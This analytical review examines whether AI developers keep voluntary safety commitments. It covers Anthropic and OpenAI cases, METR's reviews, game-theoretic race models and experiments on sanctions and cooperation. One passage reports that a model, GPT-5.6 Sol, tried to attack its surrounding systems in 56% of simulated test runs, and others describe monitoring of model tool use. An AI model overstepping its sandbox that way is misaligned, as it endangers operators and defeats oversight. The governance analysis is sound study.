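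The filters also did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August 2026 Risk Report. The gap may not have broken the policy, because since 2024 Anthropic had allowed access controls and monitoring to replace the full safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users. That depends on whether the contractors qualified and whether anyone was monitoring them. Either way, an outsider who scored Anthropic in 2025 would have recorded the safeguards as active without knowing about the exception.

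Anthropic also accepted a cost in April 2026 by forgoing general sales of Claude Mythos, its strongest model, but the policy in force did not require this, so it was not strictly keeping a promise. The company judged the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. The 2025 version of the policy had listed cyberattacks as a danger to keep assessing and had mentioned phased release as something to consider. The February 2026 rewrite removed this reference, as GovAI noted, and within two months Anthropic was doing what the deleted passage had suggested. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a valuable product, but it provides little evidence about whether written commitments cause restraint, because Anthropic had already removed the relevant text.

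OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is the closest case on record to a developer carrying out a pause commitment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that it could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. However, OpenAI attributed the wider slowdown to both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating. OpenAI said its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August.

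The framework therefore explains only part of the slowdown. We can attribute that part to it because OpenAI added monitoring for every use of Astra with tools on the day it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched, and wrote that the wider security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Staff had 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert was a false alarm, and were otherwise expected to stop the activity.

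It also reported results from the work. In a simulated version of the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, run without the usual safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for harmful cyber help, up from 59%. OpenAI ran and reported these tests itself, on a model it wanted to sell, but the results are at least a reason for releasing Astra that is based on its own safeguards. OpenAI did not publicly justify the release by pointing to careless rivals, although its framework has a clause that allows this.

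Astra was on sale 27 days after the first announcement. That delay was short by most industries' standards, though expensive for a company racing to release its best model. It doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had needed a year.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the companies, so METR's reviews of Anthropic are valuable. METR has seen unpublished material and has publicly disagreed with the company. It has a connection to the policy, since it introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and Anthropic credits it for this, but its findings have still been critical.

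In May 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much about the level of risk. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, so readers of the public version could have noticed that the evidence was thin but could not have checked the unpublished material.

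Access varied a good deal between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or ask for redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November reviews, METR spent 11 weeks on a much deeper investigation. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. The company could still redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered.

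With this access, METR found in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

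The number matters because it is close to a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic's conditional promises to delay then become relevant, and the company must get an outside review if it has heavily redacted its Risk Report. But Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report, and said that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

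METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, a METR employee who took no part in the investigation and wrote in a personal capacity, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already met that threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

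The sequence does not prove that METR forced the change. Anthropic had invited the investigation and had already planned to publish its own analysis. The estimate of 1.9, with a range that extends above and below two, also leaves room for reasonable disagreement. But the case fits GovAI's concern about incentives. When one company defines a threshold, measures its own progress towards it and faces the consequences of crossing it, an outside estimate is the only available check on whether the company is late in declaring the threshold crossed.

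METR's check is limited because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. That reason is serious, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Readers must still take the findings on trust, though trusting METR is better than trusting Anthropic because METR does not profit from the models.

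Self-reporting also deserves some credit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz began as a sceptic of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. The contractor chats are a good example. Outside reviewers are most useful for judgements where a company might fool itself, such as how fast its research is going. The company itself usually has to look first for lapses hidden in its own records.

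### Why some promises held

The same companies have kept some promises and broken or rewritten others, so dividing them into good and bad does not explain the pattern. OpenAI slowed Astra but appears to have under-resourced the Superalignment team. Anthropic activated ASL-3 but dropped its commitment to pause.

The burden of keeping a promise explains more, particularly whether the company could see where it would end. Anthropic had defined ASL-3 in detail and knew roughly what it would take to build. OpenAI could list the security controls Astra needed and work through them. A halt under the old Anthropic policy could have lasted indefinitely, since nobody had specified the required safeguards, and rivals would not have waited. Companies also gained from the promises they kept, because finishing the safeguards allowed them to release the model. Giving the Superalignment team computing power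 would have brought no such reward and left less for everything else.

Google, OpenAI and xAI were all late with documents such as model cards, or decided that they did not owe them, and nothing stopped the releases. Cost does not explain the missing documents, because a model card costs little compared with the model it describes. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the framework made safeguards a condition for going ahead, and named people had to sign off on them. Google, by contrast, could release Gemini 2.5 Pro first and write the card afterwards. This suggests that a company is more likely to keep a promise when it cannot release its product until it has complied, though Grok 4 shows how little that helps when the company has not yet adopted the rule.

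All of this is a hypothesis drawn from about ten episodes, most of them at two companies, and chosen because they left a public record. That record is uneven because journalists notice a missing system card and companies publicize a delay that required sacrifice, but a developer that quietly skips an internal test leaves no public trace. Anthropic probably looks worse in places because it discloses more. The companies also supplied most of the evidence about what they gave up to keep their promises, and they have an incentive to overstate it.

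Voluntary commitments can affect developers' decisions, since some developers have delayed valuable models while applying them. But the public can't rely on a commitment just because a company has kept it before. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment nine months after meeting ASL-3. No developer has yet faced the most important test, which is a long halt under a promise it could not rewrite, with close rivals continuing development.

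## Formal models of safety races and voluntary pledges

Nobody has seen how rivals would react if a developer abandoned a long, costly pause, so theorists study the question with game-theoretic models. They look for outcomes in which no firm would want to change its strategy, which helps identify what would have to be true for one broken promise to lead to others.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each has a 50% chance of winning if both keep their safety promises. If only one firm cuts safety, its chance rises to 80%. Each firm that cuts safety adds a 10% risk of a disaster in which each firm loses 150, so each firm's expected loss rises by 15 for every firm that cuts safety.

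| | Firm B complies | Firm B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A complies | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 5, B gets 65 |
| Firm A cuts safety | A gets 65, B gets 5 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

A firm gains 15 by cutting, whatever its rival does. It gets 65 instead of 50 if the rival complies, and 20 instead of 5 if the rival cuts. Both firms therefore cut and get 20 each, although each would get 50 if both complied. Neither firm has to be reckless or suspicious to cut, since a firm would gain by cutting even if it fully trusted its rival. A promise with no penalty for breaking it doesn't change these payoffs, so both firms still cut.

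An expected fine above 15 reverses the choice. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch 30% of offenders, the fine must exceed 50, or half the prize. If they catch only 5%, it must exceed 300, which a firm that has just lost the race might be unable to pay.

One firm's breach does not cause the other's in this game, because both would have cut anyway. A breach spreads only if cutting becomes more attractive once another firm has done it. If customers punish a lone offender, reducing its payoff by 20, but punish neither firm when both offend, cutting first yields 45, less than the 50 from mutual compliance. Cutting second still yields 20, compared with 5 for continuing to comply. Mutual compliance and mutual cutting are then both stable, and a single breach, even an accidental one, can move the firms from compliance to cutting. A competitor-contingent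 clause makes this shift easier, because a firm can follow its rival without breaking its pledge.

### Why more information can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

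The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), which falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. If μ is at least en, each team chooses full safety.

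If each team knows only its own ability, weak teams gamble to catch up and strong ones have less need to. (Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also took more risks when they were behind.) If every team's ability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A close race is therefore a dangerous one. Putting μ = 2 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

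| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals', because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to take risks. When ability matters little and enmity between teams is low, the race is safer if teams know everyone's ability than if each knows only its own.

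This poses a difficulty for voluntary commitments, since companies agree in many of them to publish what their models can do. But the teams in the model race only once and choose their safety levels without seeing anyone else's. They can use information to judge whether a gamble is worthwhile, but they have no later round in which to reward a careful rival or respond to a careless one.

### When regulation helps and when it overshoots

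*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whichever strategies have had the highest payoffs. A safe developer gives up some payoff at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer keeps that payoff and moves at a higher speed v, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has won.

Unsafe developers reach the prize v times as fast as safe ones but lose it with probability p. When the finish is near and the prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when p is above 1 − 1/v. If developers copy more successful rivals, however, safe behaviour beats unsafe behaviour only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it. If cutting corners makes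 a developer 50% faster, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

Above 78%, safe development spreads without regulation. Below 33%, developers as a group benefit from moving fast, and forcing them to slow down makes them worse off. Regulation helps only between these thresholds, where everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe developers keep winning and others copy them. Han and colleagues also included developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move, a form of retaliation that sustains cooperation in many repeated games. In short races, this did not change the thresholds. The strategy did better in long races, particularly when unsafe work was hard to detect.

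In the model, a 30% risk of disaster does not justify regulation because a developer that has a disaster loses only its winnings, and "social welfare" means the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues found the same results when they let the damage spread to other developers in the race, but they still left out harm to the public. If a disaster could kill bystanders, regulation would be worthwhile at risks far below 33%. The warning about over-regulation is reasonable for AI products that might fail commercially, but much less so for models that might help someone build a biological weapon.

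A regulator also rarely knows the true risk in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a pledge that avoids this problem. Two developers can agree to work safely before they race, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. If a signatory cheats, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to sign can work unsafely without punishment.

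At low risk, developers who openly refused to sign came to dominate, so beneficial fast, unsafe work survived. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had signed, suppressed this beneficial work whenever punishment was effective and took little from the punisher. At intermediate risk, the most successful developers signed, worked safely with other signatories, punished signatories who broke the agreement, and worked unsafely against anyone who refused to sign. Refusing no longer gave an advantage because refusers had no careful rivals to outrun. At high risk, developers worked safely without needing an agreement.

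The sanctions had to be severe to work. In the main simulations, they cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer. Some cheats survived when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender. A milder institutional penalty, which only cancelled the cheat's speed advantage, caused less over-regulation but prevented less unsafe work at intermediate risk.

These pledges are quite different from the ones AI developers have made. A developer in the model chooses whether to join, but it faces a penalty for cheating, and its partner can see that it has cheated. The White House and Seoul commitments included no penalties and gave developers no way to see whether others had cheated. The results are therefore a good argument for attaching penalties to pledges, but they give little reason to rely on pledges without them.

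### What one developer's restraint achieves

Researchers have more recently modeled how much a single careful developer can accomplish. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

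*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, each spends half its computing power on making models more capable, the transition takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If one lab adopts that slow pace alone, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. The lone lab gets 27% of the benefit of the common rule.

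That supports part of Anthropic's case for dropping its pause commitment, since restraint by one company achieves far less than restraint by all. But restraint by one company still cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, so it is hard to call pointless.

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, if the accord led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would still fall, to 54%, but with the same safety effort and a common rule on speed,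 it would fall to 4%.

The precise figures deserve little weight because the 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the reward for arriving early so that the labs would choose to race at 50%. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4%, but the gap is much smaller. More importantly, each lab in the model picks one pace and sticks to it, so labs cannot punish a rival that breaks a pledge. Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge on speed would collapse largely follows from this restriction.

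*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds it. The firms can race, or they can "pace", advancing no faster than safety knowledge does. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, pacing is stable, but both firms racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

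The size of this middle range depends on how much the firms cut into each other's profits. In the simplest version, where the danger is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. The speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed is g, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 1. At a danger level of 0.9, two evenly matched firms that pace earn about 16% more than two that race. But in a similar example, if a firm that is slightly ahead slows down for a rival that keeps racing regardless, it earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

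Firms can sustain pacing in this range if each threatens to race forever once the other races. The threat deters both firms from breaking the agreement, but if one breaks it anyway, carrying out the threat turns a single breach into a lasting race. Competitor-contingent clauses could have the same two effects. They excuse a company that weakens its safeguards after a rival does, but they might also deter the rival from doing so first, provided it believes the clauses and others can tell when it has weakened its safeguards.

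However, firms can hide their strongest models until release, and the longer they can hide them, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh found that, in the middle range, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. They suggest that placing evaluators such as METR inside companies could shorten it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) raises a related problem for a pause between the United States and China. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance takes less and less time, which leaves the other country less time to respond.

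Transparency is therefore useful in a continuing race, where a developer can respond to what it learns, but it can be harmful in a one-off contest like the one Armstrong and colleagues described. AI development looks more like a continuing race for now, with new models every few months. It would become more like a one-off contest if developers believed the next breakthrough would decide the winner.

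### How a breach could spread through an industry

With more than two firms, the outcome depends on how willing each one is to follow the others. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds running from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and the riot grows until it includes everyone. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in.

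The same thing happens with ten AI firms whose thresholds run from 0 to 9. The first firm breaks its promise regardless of what the others do, the second follows, and eventually all ten defect. If the second firm's threshold rises from 1 to 2, only the first firm defects. This change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a survey of how committed the firms were would hardly detect it.

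Granovetter warns against inferring people's attitudes from the outcome. If a developer abandons a pledge and nobody follows, the others may still be close to abandoning theirs. Mass abandonment also does not prove that firms were copying each other. In the original two-firm game, both firms have a threshold of 0, so they would cut safety at about the same time for the same reason. This would look like contagion to an outsider, but persuading one firm to comply would not restrain the other.

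Where breaches do spread, it may be easier to stop the second firm than the first. But the second firm is hard to identify in advance, because nobody has measured AI developers' thresholds. The simple model also gives every firm equal weight, although a retreat by a leading developer probably influences the rest more than one by a small company. It also leaves out the possibility that firms return to compliance.

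### The threat of a law

The economics of pollution offers a reason why companies might keep promises that carry no penalty. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models polluters that join voluntary agreements because legislators may act if they refuse. Suppose a law would cost a firm 40 and has a 50% chance of passing. The firm should accept voluntary measures costing up to 20. It may also achieve the same protection more cheaply than under the law, because it can choose its own methods. If the chance of a law drops to 10%, the firm should accept measures costing no more than 4, so a promise made under a strong threat can stop being worth keeping once the threat fades.

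In the two-firm game, the threat of a law can deter a firm from breaking its promise, as a fine does, if a breach makes the law sufficiently more likely. If the law would reduce each firm's payoff by 60, a breach must raise the law's chance of passing by more than 25 percentage points to outweigh the gain of 15. But the law would burden both firms, even if one had complied. Once the first breach has made the law likely, the second firm will break its promise too if doing so would not raise the chance much further. A fine avoids this problem because each firm pays only for its own breach.

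Firms that face a shared threat also have an incentive to free-ride. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faced an emissions tax unless it met a collective target, and found that some firms would still join the agreement while others free-rode. Partial participation can be enough for pollution, because a few firms can cut their emissions enough to meet the target, but it may not be enough for AI, where one careless developer could cause a catastrophe however careful the others were.

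Companies can also lobby against the law itself. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models polluters and environmentalists competing to influence the legislature. In this model, a voluntary agreement still always emerges and leaves society better off. Glachant (2004) is less favourable because it accounts for the fact that such agreements usually have no legal force. In the later model, they never achieve the best outcome for society, but they sometimes do better than the law that a lobbied legislature would pass. A weak AI pledge should therefore be compared with the law that would actually replace it, which may also be weak.

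### Testing the assumptions

Changes to the payoffs can reverse the result of the two-firm game. Cutting safety no longer benefits a firm if it raises the firm's chance of winning to less than 65%, or if the firm would lose more than 300 in a disaster. Firms also disagree about the danger. One that believes each cut adds 2 percentage points to the risk expects to gain 27 by cutting, while one that believes it adds 25 points expects to lose 7.5. The most optimistic firm is therefore the most likely to cut first, whether or not its optimism is justified. Many models leave out such differences. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate.

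Han and colleagues' pledges also require developers to know when a partner has cheated. Developers can realistically tell when a partner hasn't published a safety report, but not when it has failed to secure its model weights. They might then punish a partner that had done nothing wrong, or fail to notice one that had cheated.

Most of these models leave out reputation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and other commentators, who can investigate developers, acting as a form of "soft" regulation. If bad publicity reduced an offender's payoff by more than 15 in the two-firm game, whatever its rival did, both firms would comply without a fine. But customers would have to hear about the breach and care about it, and they may not care much if the offender has the best model.

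The weakest assumption in these models is probably that safety always slows development. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition need not reduce safety, since liability and the value of reliable systems can change a developer's incentives. Going first is not always an advantage either. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the rewards of being first can push firms to deploy too early, but firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

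Race models are most useful for expensive promises, such as pausing or setting aside a fifth of a company's computing power. They are less useful for late or missing system cards, which are cheap to produce. A fine far smaller than half the prize would be enough to get those documents published.

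## Experiments on how rule-breaking spreads and how sanctions change it

Race models assume that firms calculate their best move and make it. Experimenters have tested how people behave in similar situations, mostly with students playing for small sums. Many people cooperate even when they would earn more otherwise, but cooperation usually fades unless someone can punish those who stop.

### Cooperation with and without punishment

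The standard test is the public goods game. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), four students each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor, so the group receives 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one student contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that student ends up with 44 and the others with 24. As in the two-firm game, each player earns most by free-riding, whatever the others do.

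Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order. In the punishment rounds, students saw what the other members of their group had contributed and could pay to reduce those members' earnings. Each penalty point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new group each round.

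| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

By the last round, most students were contributing nothing when punishment was not possible, while 82.5% of those in fixed groups contributed everything when it was. All ten fixed groups contributed more when punishment was possible, though ten is a small sample.

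When punishment became available after ten rounds without it, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had paid a penalty. The threat alone was therefore enough to change behaviour at first, which fits the theory that companies keep voluntary promises when they expect a law. The students also carried out the threat, and in fixed groups, those who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. Because punishment was expensive, groups with it earned roughly 40% less in the first round than groups without it. Fixed groups were better off with punishment by the fourth round, but groups with changing members took until the ninth.

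Cooperation can decline even when only a minority of people are selfish. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) asked 140 students how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group. The largest group, 55%, were conditional cooperators, who contributed more if others did, while 23% would always contribute nothing. The students also played ten ordinary rounds, and contributions fell in all six sessions.

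Fischbacher and Gächter attributed the decline to people, on average, only partly matching what others gave. If everyone contributes 80% of what the others contributed in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each will contribute 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth. Unlike a riot in the threshold model, this decline doesn't need one person to start it. A series of small retreats by AI developers, each slightly weaker than the last company's policy, would fit this pattern, but it would also fit companies responding separately to the same commercial pressure.

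### Choosing to face sanctions

Fehr and Gächter decided when their students could punish each other. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, describes an experiment with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, first published in 2006, that left this choice to the participants. In each of 30 rounds, 84 people in sets of 12 chose between a community whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not. Each token spent on punishment cost the target three tokens.

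Only 37% of participants chose the community with sanctions in the first round, and they earned less than those who avoided it. By the last round, 93% chose it. Its members contributed an average of 18.3 tokens out of 20 over the whole experiment, compared with 2.9 in the community without sanctions. At least 15% of participants contributed generously and punished low contributors at their own expense as soon as they could, and this minority made the sanctions credible. Of those who switched into the community with sanctions, 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything in consecutive rounds, so selection alone does not explain the gap between the communities.

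Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The result met all their preset criteria in five cities. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the community with sanctions did not earn significantly more in that round than the one without. More than half of participants in every city chose sanctions from the start, so the initial reluctance did not replicate. The attraction of sanctions therefore looks fairly robust, at least among European laboratory participants.

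The experiment does not establish that AI companies will move towards strict enforcement on their own, because their incentives differ from those of the participants. Participants who stayed outside the community with sanctions got nothing from its members' contributions. An AI company that stays outside a strict safety regime still benefits if its rivals' caution prevents a catastrophe, and it may also win their customers. The companies' situation would be closer to the experiment if, for example, a large market admitted only companies that accepted enforcement.

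### Does one visible violation lead to others?

Seeing that someone has broken one rule may also make people more willing to break another. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg tested this on passers-by in Groningen, the Netherlands, in *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008). In one experiment, they attached flyers to bicycles parked in an alley with a sign prohibiting graffiti. When the walls were clean, 33% of 77 cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground or hung it on another bicycle, compared with 69% of another 77 after the researchers had covered the walls in graffiti.

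Their other experiments gave similar results. The share of people who ignored a no-entry sign and squeezed through a gap in a fence rose from 27% to 82% when bicycles were illegally locked to the fence. Littering in a car park rose from 30% to 58% when shoppers had apparently not returned their trolleys, and littering near a station rose from 52% to 80% when people could hear illegal fireworks. The researchers also left an envelope with a visible €5 note sticking out of a mailbox. It was stolen by 13% of passers-by when the area was clean, 27% when the mailbox had graffiti on it, and 25% when there was litter around it.

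Graffiti led people in these experiments to litter and steal, so they were not simply copying what they saw. If companies react similarly, a missing system card might weaken their respect for other commitments too. But each comparison used a single place at different times, so other changes between those times could explain some of the difference in behavior.

Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation*, ran three field experiments in Munich and again found that violations encouraged further violations, but only when the stakes were low. In *Looking Through Broken Windows*, a meta-analysis of 96 studies of neighbourhood disorder, O'Brien, Farrell and Welsh (2019) found no consistent evidence that disorder makes residents more aggressive or more negative about their neighbourhood. The studies that did report such effects tended to have weaker designs.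 This undermines the claim that small violations gradually produce serious ones, though it does not refute the littering experiments, which measured something else.

For AI developers, this research is most relevant to small, visible promises. Skipping a system card is a bit like littering, because the company has little at stake and everyone can see the result. A decision to abandon a pause involves billions of dollars and months of internal argument, and there is little reason to think a rival's late documentation would affect it.

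### Mild laws and small fines

In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, Tyran and Feld (2006) used a public goods game with groups of three to study penalties too small to make a violation unprofitable. A severe fine produced almost full contributions. A mild fine, which left free-riding profitable, made little difference when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions were much higher in groups that had voted for it.

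Tyran and Feld argue that a vote for the fine signals that others intend to cooperate, which encourages conditional cooperators. A selection effect probably also explains some of the difference, because groups that vote for a fine are likely to contain more people who were already willing to contribute. Still, a weak AI law might achieve more if the leading developers had publicly supported it, unless they did so because it required little of them.

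A small fine can make behaviour worse. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Apparently, parents had been arriving on time partly out of consideration for the staff, and now felt that they could pay for extra time.

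A modest fine may therefore not be enough to get missing safety documents published. The fine would have to exceed what the delay was worth to the company, or executives might treat it as a fee and worry less about the embarrassment. An order to withdraw a model until its system card is published would avoid this problem because the company could not pay to keep selling the model.

### AI races in the laboratory

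In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online played companies racing in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned 1.4 more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points but could then lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback depended on how often the winner had played unsafe, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

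The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They found neither effect. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just played safe and was level with the rival, the odds of playing unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of unsafe play, for example, to about 65%.

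The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. The link between falling behind and taking risks was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the estimate had the opposite sign for players who had just played unsafe. The researchers also warn that these patterns do not establish causation. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would have taken without competition.

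It did not test pledges or penalties either. Teesside University lists sanctions, rewards and safety agreements among the subjects of a project on AI-race experiments, and its results would be more useful here. Groups have also played Intelligence Rising, a board game about AI competition that a team of academics has been developing since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the sessions supported fears of runaway competition. But role-play without a comparison group cannot show whether competition or the design of the scenario caused the players' recklessness.

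Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race in place of people. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development 33% of the time. Each model also behaved much more uniformly than the human players, so even a model with a similar average, such as GPT-5.4-nano at 54%, was a poor substitute for a group of people.

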